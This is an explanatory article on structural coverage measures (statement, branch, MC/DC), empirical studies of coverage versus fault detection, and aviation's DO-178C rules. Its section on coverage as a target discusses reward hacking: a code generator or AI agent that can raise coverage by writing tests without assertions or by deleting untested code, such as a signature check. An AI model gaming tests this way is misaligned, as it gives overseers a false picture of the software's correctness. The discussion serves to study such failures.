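# Structural coverage requirements and code generators that optimize for passing tests

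## What structural coverage measures

Structural coverage is the share of a program's parts that a set of tests executes. While the tests run, a tool records which lines execute and which way each decision goes, then reports a percentage. Civil aviation authorities ask for coverage figures before they approve airborne software, with stricter measures for software whose failure would be more dangerous, and many companies require some level of coverage in ordinary development. Structural coverage is also an obvious candidate for checking AI systems that write code until a set of tests passes.

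People want to know whether a test suite will catch enough bugs. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that the only obvious way to find out is to have a list of all the bugs, which would make the tests unnecessary. Coverage can be measured without such a list. It also provides information when every test passes, which is when it is hardest to tell whether the program is sound or the suite is weak.

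### Statements, branches and conditions

The common measures are all fractions of one form. For a program P and a set of tests T,

C(P,T) = elements of P that T exercises ÷ elements of P.

They differ in what they count as an element:

- Statement coverage = statements that at least one test runs ÷ executable statements.
- Branch coverage = decision outcomes that at least one test takes ÷ decision outcomes, of which every "if" has two.
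- MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) = conditions that the tests show to change their decision's outcome on their own ÷ conditions.

For example, a function might calculate a shop's delivery charge. Empty orders have no charge. The standard fee is 5, but members who spend 50 or more don't pay it. Express delivery adds 10.

```python
def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    if total <= 0:
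        return 0
    fee = 5
    if member and total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    if express:
        fee = fee + 10
    return fee
```

The function has eight executable statements, six decision outcomes and four conditions (`total <= 0`, `member`, `total >= 50` and `express`). The three coverage figures change as follows when a tester adds four tests one at a time.

| Test added | total, member, express | Right answer | Statement | Branch | MC/DC |
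|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 60, yes, yes | 10 | 7/8 = 88% | 3/6 = 50% | 0/4 = 0% |
| Test 2 | 0, no, no | 0 | 8/8 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Test 3 | 60, no, no | 5 | 100% | 6/6 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Test 4 | 20, yes, no | 5 | 100% | 100% | 4/4 = 100% |

Two tests are enough for full statement coverage, but both would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the membership rule. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) show the same weakness with a two-line fragment in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide, and repeat an older textbook's judgment that statement coverage is "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

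Test 3 catches the "or" and completes branch coverage. But Tests 1 to 3 would still pass if the code checked only `member` instead of `member and total >= 50`, which would waive the fee for every member regardless of order size. Only Test 4, a member with a small order, fails on that code.

Aviation texts use the term "decision coverage" where most programmers say "branch coverage". In those texts, a decision is any Boolean expression, even one whose value the program only stores in a variable, while branch coverage applies only to points where execution can go two ways. The two measures are equivalent for this function.

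### MC/DC and masking

In the vocabulary of MC/DC, a condition is a single true-or-false term such as `member`, and a decision is the whole expression built from conditions. Full MC/DC requires every decision to come out both ways and every condition to take both values, but the demand that matters most is that each condition be shown to change the outcome independently. The three tests that Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) give for "A and B" in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* are these:

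| A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |

The top and bottom rows differ only in A, and the result flips, so A matters. The top and middle rows show the same for B. Testers call two such tests an independence pair.

The combination missing from the table, both false, would add nothing, because changing either condition from there leaves the result false while the other masks it. A condition is masked when the values of other conditions prevent it from affecting the result. For example, anything "and" false is false, and anything "or" true is true. Short-circuiting relies on masking in one direction, since many languages skip the right-hand term when the left-hand one already determines the result. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) explains that masking also works in the other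 direction, so a false B makes A irrelevant even though the machine has already evaluated A.

There are two main readings of "independently". Under unique-cause MC/DC, only the condition in question may change between the two tests of a pair. Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change too, provided their changes cannot influence the result. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines both through the Boolean difference

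δF(x)/δxᵢ = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) ⊕ F(x₁, …, ¬xᵢ, …, xₙ),

where F is the decision, x is a test (one truth value per condition) and ⊕ is exclusive or. The difference is true exactly when flipping condition i at x flips the decision. Tests x and y form a masking pair for condition i if xᵢ ≠ yᵢ, F(x) ≠ F(y), and the difference is true at both x and y. A unique-cause pair must also have xⱼ = yⱼ for every other condition j.

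Chilenski works through the example "A or (B and C)". A affects the result only when "B and C" is false, which is true of three combinations of B and C. The unique-cause form requires the same combination in both tests, which leaves three possible pairs of tests. The masking form allows any of the three combinations in each test, which gives nine pairs. One of the nine goes from A false, B true, C false to A true, B false, C true. All three conditions change, but only A's change affects the result because "B and C" is false in both tests.

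The looser form has a practical justification, because aviation's definition treats the two A's in "(A and B) or (A and C)" as separate conditions, and no tester can change one without changing the other. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) therefore treats the unique-cause form as inapplicable to expressions with repeated conditions. Such expressions seem to be uncommon. Chilenski found strongly coupled conditions, where changing one always changes another, in 72 of 20,256 expressions from five airborne systems.

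Both forms need far fewer tests than trying every combination, which takes 2ⁿ tests for n conditions. Unique-cause MC/DC needs at least n+1 tests, one to start and at least one more for each condition. Chilenski shows that the lower bound for the masking form is 2√n, rounded up, for expressions in which each condition occurs once, not the n+1 that people often quote for MC/DC in general. This bound follows because each condition needs its own pair of tests, one that makes the decision true and one that makes it false, and k tests contain at most (k/2)² such pairs.

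| Conditions | Unique-cause minimum (n+1) | Masking minimum (2√n, rounded up) | Every combination (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 | 512 |
| 36 | 37 | 12 | about 69 billion |

Hayhurst and colleagues set the 36-condition case as an exercise. At 100 tests a second, running every combination would take almost 22 years.

MC/DC can miss errors even within the logic of a decision, because it treats `total >= 50` as one true-or-false term. If the programmer types `>` by mistake, the four delivery tests still pass and score 100%, since none of them has a total of exactly 50. Such comparisons made up 32% of the 28,330 conditions in Chilenski's airborne code. Chilenski proposed an extension that tests each comparison at the boundary and just to either side of it, but did not settle whether the extra tests would be worth the effort.

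### From running a fault to noticing it

A test exposes a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, the code puts the program into a wrong internal state (infection), that state carries through to an output (propagation), and something checks the output and finds it wrong. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits Li and Offutt with adding the checking step to an older model that stopped at propagation.

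Statement and branch coverage measure only whether tests execute each statement and take each branch. MC/DC is slightly stricter because tests must also show that each condition can change its decision's outcome, but that outcome doesn't have to affect what the program returns.

Suppose the line `fee = 5` were mistakenly written as `fee = 7`. Test 2 never reaches the line because an empty order returns early. Test 1 runs the line, but the membership rule then overwrites the fee with 0, so the output is still correct. In Test 3, the 7 reaches the output, so the test would catch the error if it asserted that the fee equals 5, but not if it asserted only that the fee is positive.

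Suppose the express line reads `fee = 10` when it should add 10 to the existing fee. Only Test 1 uses express delivery, and the fee in that test is 0 before the line runs, so the faulty and correct lines both produce 10. The program therefore passes the full suite, which has 100% coverage on all three measures and an exact assertion after every call, even though it undercharges every express customer who owes the standard fee.

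A test that executes a fault and passes anyway is coincidentally correct. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) studies such tests in a collection of bugs from real projects. It does not distinguish between a wrong value that disappears before execution ends and one that remains in a part of the final state that the test does not check, and the developer sees a pass in both cases.

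Whatever decides whether a test's result is right is the test oracle, and in most suites the oracle is the assertions. Nothing in the coverage formula mentions it, so a test can do without one:

```python
def test_delivery_fee():
    delivery_fee(60, True, True)
    delivery_fee(0, False, False)
    delivery_fee(60, False, False)
    delivery_fee(20, True, False)
```

This test has full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage. It would still pass if the function returned −400 for every order, because only a crash can make it fail. Groce and colleagues observe that an oracle for crashes is trivial to build, while one for full functional correctness can be profoundly difficult. Checking results, which coverage leaves out, is therefore often the difficult part of testing. Aviation guidance tries to close this gap. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, it counts code as exercised only if the test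 has also compared the code's behavior with the requirements, but a coverage tool does not measure that comparison.

Planting faults in a program is one way to check whether its tests do more than execute the code. A mutant is a copy of the program with one planted fault, and the mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests detect. For example, five mutants of the delivery function might contain these faults, one each: "or" for "and", `> 50` for `>= 50`, `< 0` for `<= 0`, `fee = 7` for `fee = 5`, and the faulty express line. With exact assertions, the four tests detect three of the five mutants, a score of 60%, and miss the `> 50` and express faults. Without assertions, the score falls to zero, although coverage is 100% in both cases.

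Planted faults are still only a stand-in for the bugs that occur in actual development. Groce and colleagues warn that comparing coverage with mutation scores may make coverage look more useful than it is. Most methods of making mutants produce at least one per statement, so running more statements gives a suite a chance to detect more mutants. Real faults may not be spread so evenly.

### When the figure becomes the goal

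So far, coverage has been a measurement taken after the tests have run. It becomes a coverage target when someone requires or rewards a certain level of it. Coverage, C(P,T), depends on both the program P and the test set T, and *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) likewise writes each criterion as a condition on the two together. Anyone who wants a higher figure can therefore change either the program or the tests.

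The easiest way for a generator to raise coverage by changing T is the one described above, adding calls without assertions. The easiest way by changing P is to delete whatever the tests do not run. For example, Test 1 alone covers seven of the delivery function's eight statements. If the generator removes the opening `if` and its `return 0`, the same test covers six out of six. Coverage rises from 88% to 100% without a new test, but the shop now charges 5 for sending an empty order. Rewriting complicated Boolean expressions as several simple ones can also make MC/DC easier to achieve, as Gay and colleagues demonstrate on avionics software.

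By the same arithmetic, missing code does not lower the coverage figure, because unwritten code is not in the denominator. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) note in their *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* that structural coverage will generally reveal functions that are not in the requirements, but generally not a required function that nobody wrote.

An optimizer, meaning any process that searches for a high score, may control the tests (T), the program (P), or both. A test generator with a coverage target controls T, while a code generator that keeps editing until a fixed set of tests passes controls P. An AI agent that writes a feature along with its tests controls both, so it can change one instead of the other to raise its score.

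According to Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on monetary policy, a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in AI training with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. At first, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the system toward unusual outputs that are poorly represented in the data behind the proxy, where superficial features dominate the score. Coverage could fail in much the same way. People who write tests to find out whether their code works usually include assertions, so higher coverage in their test suites may well indicate more careful checking. Rewarding a process for coverage alone gives it no incentive to check the code's behavior as they do.

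Goodhart's law has exceptions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the effect of optimizing a proxy hard depends on how common extreme values are. If they are more common in the goal than in the gap between proxy and goal, hard optimization remains useful. As they become more common in the gap, further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful. These results are an awkward fit for coverage because it cannot exceed 100%. A suite with exact assertions and a suite that only calls the code can both reach that limit, and if coverage is all that counts, the choice between them is likely to depend on which is easier to write.

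How often is a proxy safe to optimize without any such worry? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal answer in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy without achieving the goal it stands for. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent follows a policy π, a possibly random rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average, usually with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions, a proxy and the true one, are hackable if they disagree in direction about some pair of policies:

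J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region with volume, where the action probabilities can be changed slightly in every direction. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the functions is constant. The theorem covers the set of all policies, the set of policies within some small distance of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so restricting attention to good policies does not help. The proof uses the fact that average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two nonconstant linear functions on a region with volume do not increase in exactly the same direction, there is some direction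 in which one rises while the other falls.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that do not depend on earlier history, and a set of policies that has volume. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second result also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line, and rederived the main theorem from a more general theory.

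Coverage and fault detection are hackable by this definition, as the delivery function proves. Test 3 alone, with its assertion, runs five of the eight statements and detects two of the five mutants, while the four bare calls run all eight statements and detect no mutants. The theorem suggests that a better formula would not easily fix this. A language model samples its output at random, so training moves it through a continuous range of probabilities over possible test suites. If training can shift those probabilities freely, any non-constant replacement for coverage will also be hackable unless it ranks every mixture of suites exactly as fault detection does.

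This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because one reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, however unlikely a search is to find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their notion of an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward satisfies it, and instead defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward. Only experiments can show how much fault detection an actual optimizer loses when it pursues coverage.

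Based on their theorem, Skalse and colleagues propose limiting the policies available to the optimizer or how hard it optimizes. For coverage, these limits depend largely on who writes the program P and who writes the tests T. This raises the question of which kinds of bad code a coverage requirement still rules out when an optimizer writes P, T or both.

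## Whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults

How much fault detection an optimizer loses by pursuing coverage depends partly on how strongly the two correlate when nobody is optimizing for coverage. Researchers have tried to measure this correlation for more than thirty years and still disagree.

The early studies used very small programs. Frankl and Weiss (1993) worked with Pascal programs of at most 78 lines, and Hutchins and colleagues (1994) with C programs of at most 512. Both teams studied branch coverage and all-uses coverage, which requires tests to follow each value from where the program assigns it to everywhere the program uses it. The survey in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reports that Frankl and Weiss found no relation between branch coverage and fault detection once they accounted for the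 number of tests. Hutchins and colleagues found that fault detection rose with both measures, and faster at high coverage.

Namin and Andrews (2009) studied C and C++ programs of up to 5,680 lines. Fault detection rose with all four coverage measures they tried, though not always strongly, and suite size also mattered. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) recounts that they also noted that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage were unattainable in practice. If coverage and size nearly always rise together, it is hard to tell which accounts for the faults found.

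### Two studies from 2014

In 2014, two papers at the same conference used far larger samples and came to opposite conclusions.

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five open-source Java projects of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with a test suite written by its developers. From each suite they drew random subsets of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests, omitting sizes larger than the suite. They drew 1,000 subsets of each size, for a total of 31,000. For each subset they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition coverage (a close relative of MC/DC), and counted the mutants it detected.

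They scored each suite in two ways. The raw score is the share of all mutants the suite detects, and the normalized score is the share it detects among mutants in code it runs. Suppose suite A covers 50% of the code and detects 80% of the mutants there, while suite B covers 60% and detects 70%. If mutants are spread evenly, B has the better raw score, 42% to 40%, although A checks the code it runs more thoroughly. Some correlation between coverage and the raw score is automatic because no suite can detect a mutant in code it never runs, and the normalized score removes this effect.

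Their correlation measure was Kendall's τ. It compares suites two at a time and subtracts the share of pairs in which coverage and effectiveness disagree about the better suite from the share in which they agree. A τ of 0.80 therefore means agreement on about 90% of pairs. With suites of all sizes pooled, statement coverage did well on four of the five projects:

| Project | Tests in full suite | τ with raw score | τ with normalized score |
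|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 1,415 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 7,947 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 628 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 1,764 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 3,857 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In HSQLDB, a database system, the higher-coverage suites contained tests that ran a lot of code and detected few of the mutants in it.

Inozemtseva and Holmes then compared only suites with the same number of tests, and the correlations always fell. For Joda Time, they dropped to essentially zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. In general, coverage still had a moderate correlation with the raw score but a low correlation with the normalized score. They concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested code but should not be used as a quality target.

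The choice of coverage measure made little difference, since the three measures ranked the suites in almost the same order (τ of 0.91 or 0.92 between any two). Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data support this only weakly, because the aviation rule requires full coverage, while the developers' complete suites reached between 9% and 70% modified condition coverage, and no subset could have higher coverage than the suite it came from. Several older studies had found that the benefit appears only at high coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge this, and reply that a relationship which starts at 90% is no use to most developers, which may be true, but avionics developers have to reach that level anyway.

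A second weakness is how the study counted mutants. Some mutants are equivalent, which means they behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant the full suite missed was equivalent and left it out, which removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI. By that rule, the four tests of the delivery function would score 100% instead of 60%, because the two mutants they miss would not be counted. The scores therefore don't measure how well a suite detects faults that the developers' own tests could not catch.

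Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, examined whether the coverage of a project's existing test suite indicates how good that suite is. They collected 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests, and got mutation scores for 259. Each project contributed one data point, the coverage and mutation score of its existing suite. They did the same with suites from Randoop, a tool that generates tests at random and uses the results of earlier tests to guide later ones. They measured coverage of statements, branches, blocks (stretches of code without a branch) and paths (routes through a function).

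| Coverage measure | R², developers' suites | τ, developers' suites | R², Randoop suites | τ, Randoop suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Block | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Branch | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Path | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Statement coverage came out best in every column. Project size and code complexity added nothing significant once statement coverage was in the model.

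The often-cited R² of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks. R² usually measures how much better a model predicts than the plain average does. Gopinath and colleagues forced their line through zero, reasonably, because a suite that runs nothing detects nothing. For such a line, the usual software compares the model with a prediction of zero for every project, which is much easier to beat. Their published t-statistic of 59.88 on 232 projects reproduces this version of the figure: 59.88² ÷ (59.88² + 231) = 0.94. The τ of 0.82 does not have this problem and is still high. It means that in about 91% of pairs, the project with more statement coverage also had the higher mutation score.

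Coverage was less useful for ranking suites with high coverage. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, τ fell to 0.46, or agreement on roughly 73% of pairs. Anyone who sets a target of 80% will mostly see suites in this range.

Gopinath and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the success of statement coverage. Suppose a program has n statements with k mutants each, and a suite detects every mutant it reaches. A suite with statement coverage c then detects nkc of the nk mutants, so its mutation score is exactly c. Branch coverage doesn't match the mutation score in this way, because it gives a branch with one statement the same weight as a branch with fifty. The explanation fits their data, in which the number of mutants closely followed the number of statements. It also supports the warning by Groce and colleagues that evaluating coverage with mutants may make it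 look more effective than it is.

The fitted line was mutation score = 0.87 × statement coverage. Developers in these projects usually checked what the code did when they ran it, but that isn't true everywhere. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) studied JavaScript projects with snapshot tests, which save a program's output and fail if it later changes, whether or not the saved output was right. Median statement coverage was 86.7% across 249 projects. In the 51 projects where mutation testing worked, the median mutation score was 36.5% overall and 68.4% for mutants in code that the tests ran, so in the median project the tests missed nearly a third of the faults planted in code they ran.

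### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in the suites the two teams compared can explain why their results conflict. The kind of fault cannot, because both teams used mutants made with the same tool. Gopinath and colleagues compared suites from different projects, with coverage ranging from near zero to 100%. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared random subsets of one suite. Two random sets of 100 tests from the same 3,857 share the same authors and the same habits of assertion, and they tend to have similar coverage, so they differ mostly by chance.

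Groce and colleagues compared branch coverage with the number of real faults found in two versions of SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. For each version, they used 192 suites of random tests, each generated in 30 minutes of computing. Coverage and faults found correlated moderately in both versions, at 0.31 and 0.36. But half of the suites came from an improved generator that tends to raise both coverage and fault detection. When the suites were grouped by version and generator, the correlation vanished in three of the four groups and was 0.29 in the other. Higher coverage indicated the better generator, but it mostly did not indicate which of two suites from the same generator would find more faults.

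They propose that researchers should expect only a "weak coverage hypothesis" to hold, in which coverage predicts fault detection among suites from different people or methods, perhaps because a common cause, such as a more careful tester, improves both. The hypothesis does not apply to random subsets of a single suite.

Inozemtseva and Holmes held suite size fixed, while Gopinath and colleagues left it out of their main model because it was correlated with project size. When Gopinath and colleagues replaced project size with suite size, they got the same results, except that suite size had a clear effect alongside branch coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes object that a variable will seem to add little if the model already contains another variable correlated with it. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own method, because holding suite size fixed removes most of the variation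 in coverage.

### Real faults

Neither study provides much evidence about the bugs that programmers make. Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015), in *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, used 67 real bugs from HTTPClient, a networking library, and 92 from Rhino, a JavaScript engine. For each bug, they ran Randoop for five minutes on the corrected version of the program and reduced the resulting test suite to five smaller ones, from 0.2% to 10% of its size. They counted a bug as detected if a suite passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

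Statement coverage had a correlation of 0.57 with bug detection for HTTPClient and 0.77 for Rhino, and branch coverage had 0.60 and 0.74. These are respectable figures for real bugs, but the tests were generated automatically, and even the full suites covered on average only 37% of lines in HTTPClient and 27% in Rhino. Kochhar and colleagues did not hold suite size fixed, and for HTTPClient, size alone had a stronger correlation with detection than coverage did, at 0.70. The tests also had an unusually good oracle in the corrected program, which nobody has while the bug is still unknown.

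In *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017) measured how much of the code in 100 large open-source Java projects was covered by the projects' own tests, then counted the bugs people reported against each release afterwards. Coverage had an insignificant correlation with the number of bugs at the project level and no correlation at the file level.

This is a harder test for coverage than any of the others, because the number of reported bugs depends on much besides the test suite. A popular project gets more reports than an obscure one with the same faults. Developers may also write the most tests for the code that worries them most, so well-covered files could have as many bugs as the rest even after tests had removed many. High coverage was no sign of a release with few bugs, but for these reasons the result doesn't show that the tests were useless.

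Comparing covered with uncovered code avoids some of these problems, and *Is Code Coverage Effective in Preventing Bugs?* (2016) recommends it as one of the best ways to check whether coverage works. *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) applies the method to 16,000 bug reports and fixes from SAP HANA, a large commercial database. Covered code had a significantly lower density of later bugs. This evidence from real faults favors coverage, but it does not prove that the tests prevented the bugs, because developers still choose what to cover.

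Groce and colleagues discuss two security bugs that illustrate the difference between faults. In Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated line made the program jump past the step that verifies a server's signature. No test could run that step, so a coverage report would have shown it as unexecuted, and a rule of 100% statement coverage would have forced someone to investigate. Heartbleed, in the OpenSSL encryption library, let an attacker ask for more data than existed and receive whatever lay next to it in memory. Tests can run every line around that fault without exposing it. According to Groce and colleagues, suites that could catch Heartbleed would probably have the same statement and branch coverage as suites that could not.

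### The dispute over suite size

Chen and colleagues, who include both Gopinath and Holmes, made the fullest attempt to settle the argument. They object on statistical and causal grounds to drawing random suites of a fixed size and correlating their scores with fault detection.

The statistical problem arises when the outcome is a single real fault, which a suite either detects or misses. An ordinary correlation coefficient cannot reach 1 when one variable is continuous, like coverage, and the other is yes or no. Even if every suite above some coverage level detected the fault and every suite below it missed, many different coverage values would share one outcome, and no straight line would fit them. If the continuous variable follows a normal distribution and a share p of suites detects the fault, the largest possible correlation is

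r_max = exp(−z²/2) ÷ √(2πp(1−p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. At p = 0.5 this comes to about 0.8, and at p = 0.1 or 0.9 to about 0.58. As p approaches 0 or 1, it goes to zero. The usual labels for weak and strong correlations assume a maximum of 1, so they mislead here.

Chen and colleagues work through a fault called Closure-100, from the Defects4J collection of real Java bugs. The pool holds N = 6,068 tests, of which K = 23 detect the fault. A random suite of n tests detects it with probability

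p = 1 − C(N−K, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b tests from a. A suite of 10% of the pool has about 607 tests. It leaves out any given test with probability 0.9, and so leaves out all 23 with probability of roughly 0.9²³, or 0.09. The detection probability is therefore 0.91, which caps the correlation near 0.56.

The same two formulas give the ceiling at other sizes. The last column shows the correlations Chen and colleagues observed between mutation score and detection of this fault.

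| Suite size | Chance of detecting the fault | Largest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of pool | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Nearly all of the drop in the last column comes from the ceiling, since the observed correlation stays between 55% and 60% of the ceiling throughout. The drop therefore doesn't show that the mutation score stops mattering as suites grow. Chen and colleagues warn against treating such ratios as corrected correlations, because the exact ceiling depends on how the scores are distributed. Of the 231 faults they examined, 15% had a ceiling below 0.1 at this 10% suite size, so even a perfect predictor would show almost no correlation for those faults.

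This argument mainly challenges a 2018 paper by Papadakis and others, who used fixed suite sizes to argue that mutation scores are poor indicators of real faults. It also makes the 2015 results of Kochhar and colleagues look stronger, because their correlation of 0.77 for Rhino is close to the highest value the formula allows. It does not weaken Inozemtseva and Holmes's evidence against coverage, because they correlated coverage with a mutation score, and the cap applies only to yes-or-no outcomes.

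The causal objection does apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes. They treated size as a confounder, a separate factor that raises both coverage and fault detection and so creates a false link between them. Chen and colleagues point out that correlations cannot distinguish this explanation from others. In one alternative, a developer who wants more coverage writes more tests, and those tests find more faults. Size is then a result of seeking coverage, and holding size fixed removes part of the benefit that the study was supposed to measure. In another, a developer wants to test well, and size, coverage and fault detection all increase as a result.

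In the delivery function, for example, a tester with three tests and full branch coverage adds Test 4 only to complete MC/DC, and Test 4 catches the waived fee that the others miss. The coverage requirement made the suite larger, so a comparison restricted to suites of equal size would leave out the improvement from adding Test 4.

The number of tests is also not a natural thing to hold fixed. Programmers don't set out to write exactly 100 tests, and they can merge ten tests into one without changing what is checked. But the effort of testing still matters. If coverage worked only by making people write more tests, a manager could ask for more tests and skip the coverage tool. To find out whether coverage does more than that, we need to compare suites of equal size, some chosen for coverage and others chosen in another way.

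### Choosing tests for coverage

Chen and colleagues ran such a comparison on the 231 real faults, using the tests that developers had written for each program. One procedure picks tests in random order, keeps only those that cover something new, and stops when the suite covers everything the developers' tests can cover. A second procedure instead keeps tests that detect new mutants. The researchers ran each procedure 100 times per fault and calculated how often a random suite of the same size would have detected the fault.

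Test suites chosen for coverage were, on average, at least as good as suites of the same size chosen for mutants, until there was nothing left to cover. Both were better than randomly chosen suites. Coverage therefore provided information beyond the number of tests, although the fixed-size correlations had seemed to suggest otherwise.

The advantage of mutants came later. A suite that covers everything gives no further guidance on what to add, while many mutants are still undetected at that point. Suites that detected every detectable mutant were larger and found more faults. The best approach at every size was to choose for coverage first and then switch to mutants, which resembles Google's practice. (Whether a mutation score would make a better requirement is a separate question, for a later section.)

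Coverage did worse when Chen and colleagues used it to shrink suites that detected the fault. The smaller suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect it, while most suites reduced on the basis of mutants kept theirs. A coverage requirement accepts both the original suite and the one reduced by coverage, because their coverage is identical.

To explain such losses, Chen and colleagues define the probabilistic coupling between a test goal and a fault as the probability that a test which meets the goal also detects the fault. If the delivery function has `fee = 7` instead of `fee = 5`, Tests 1, 3 and 4 all run the faulty line but only Tests 3 and 4 fail, so the coupling between covering that line and detecting the fault is 2/3. A selector that happens to keep only Tests 1 and 2 reaches 100% statement coverage and misses the fault. Branch coverage does better in this case because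 it requires a test in which the membership rule does not apply. Both such tests, 3 and 4, detect the fault, so the coupling is 1. For the faulty express line, the coupling is 0 among these four tests because the only one that uses express delivery passes.

For each of the 231 faults, Chen and colleagues took the highest coupling of any goal, which closely approximated the chance that an adequate suite would detect the fault. Coverage is therefore a good guide to faults that appear whenever the right line or branch runs. Detecting a fault that also needs a particular input depends on which of the covering tests are in the suite, and coverage doesn't distinguish between those tests.

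Every fault in this experiment had at least one test in the pool that detected it, so Chen and colleagues measured whether coverage helps to pick out a good test that already exists. An important limit is that they did not measure whether a coverage target leads anyone to write that test.

### From a correlation to a target

None of these researchers gave anyone a coverage target to meet. A target changes which suites people write, so a correlation among the suites studied is no evidence of whether suites written to meet a target would find as many faults at the same coverage.

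Gopinath and colleagues' high correlation is no evidence that a coverage target would work, because projects with high coverage may simply have had developers who cared about testing, and a target does not make developers care. The low correlations that Inozemtseva and Holmes found are no evidence against targets either. Even if coverage predicted nothing among random subsets of existing tests, a target might lead developers to test neglected code with their usual assertions and find real faults.

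The selection experiment is closer to the case of an optimizer, because its procedure chooses tests to increase coverage. The procedure found faults efficiently at first, but coverage then stopped guiding its choices, and it could end with a suite much weaker at finding faults than others with the same coverage. However, it chose only among tests that people had written, which already contained assertions. An optimizer that writes its own tests can leave out the assertions, and could lose far more fault detection. A later section covers a 2026 replication on how far AI-written tests keep the relationship between coverage and fault detection found in human-written tests.

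Low coverage is more dependable evidence than high coverage because it doesn't rest on a correlation. An uncovered line is untested no matter who wrote the suite, so it is still a warning when an optimizer wrote it, as long as the optimizer cannot also edit the program. In the case of "goto fail", a generator that could edit the program could reach 100% coverage by deleting the signature check that no test could run. The program would behave exactly as before, with the same security hole, but the coverage report would no longer show a problem.

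## MC/DC in aviation: what the rule asks and what it finds

Deleting the signature check would not satisfy the coverage rule for airborne software, because developers must first test the software against its requirements and only then look at coverage. A requirement to reject servers with invalid signatures would need a test, and that test would fail whether the check was unreachable or deleted.

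The rule is part of DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software normally follow to get approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart. DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011, but most research on the rule concerns the older version, which set the same coverage levels.

### From requirements to coverage

A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst that could happen if it fails. The level determines how much coverage the developers need and whether someone independent has to verify that coverage.

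| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC | Yes |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision | Yes |
| C | Major | Statement | No |
| D | Minor | None | No |

Independence means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it. DO-178C adds that whoever writes code from the detailed requirements should not also write the tests from them. An AI agent that writes a function and its tests would be doing both jobs.

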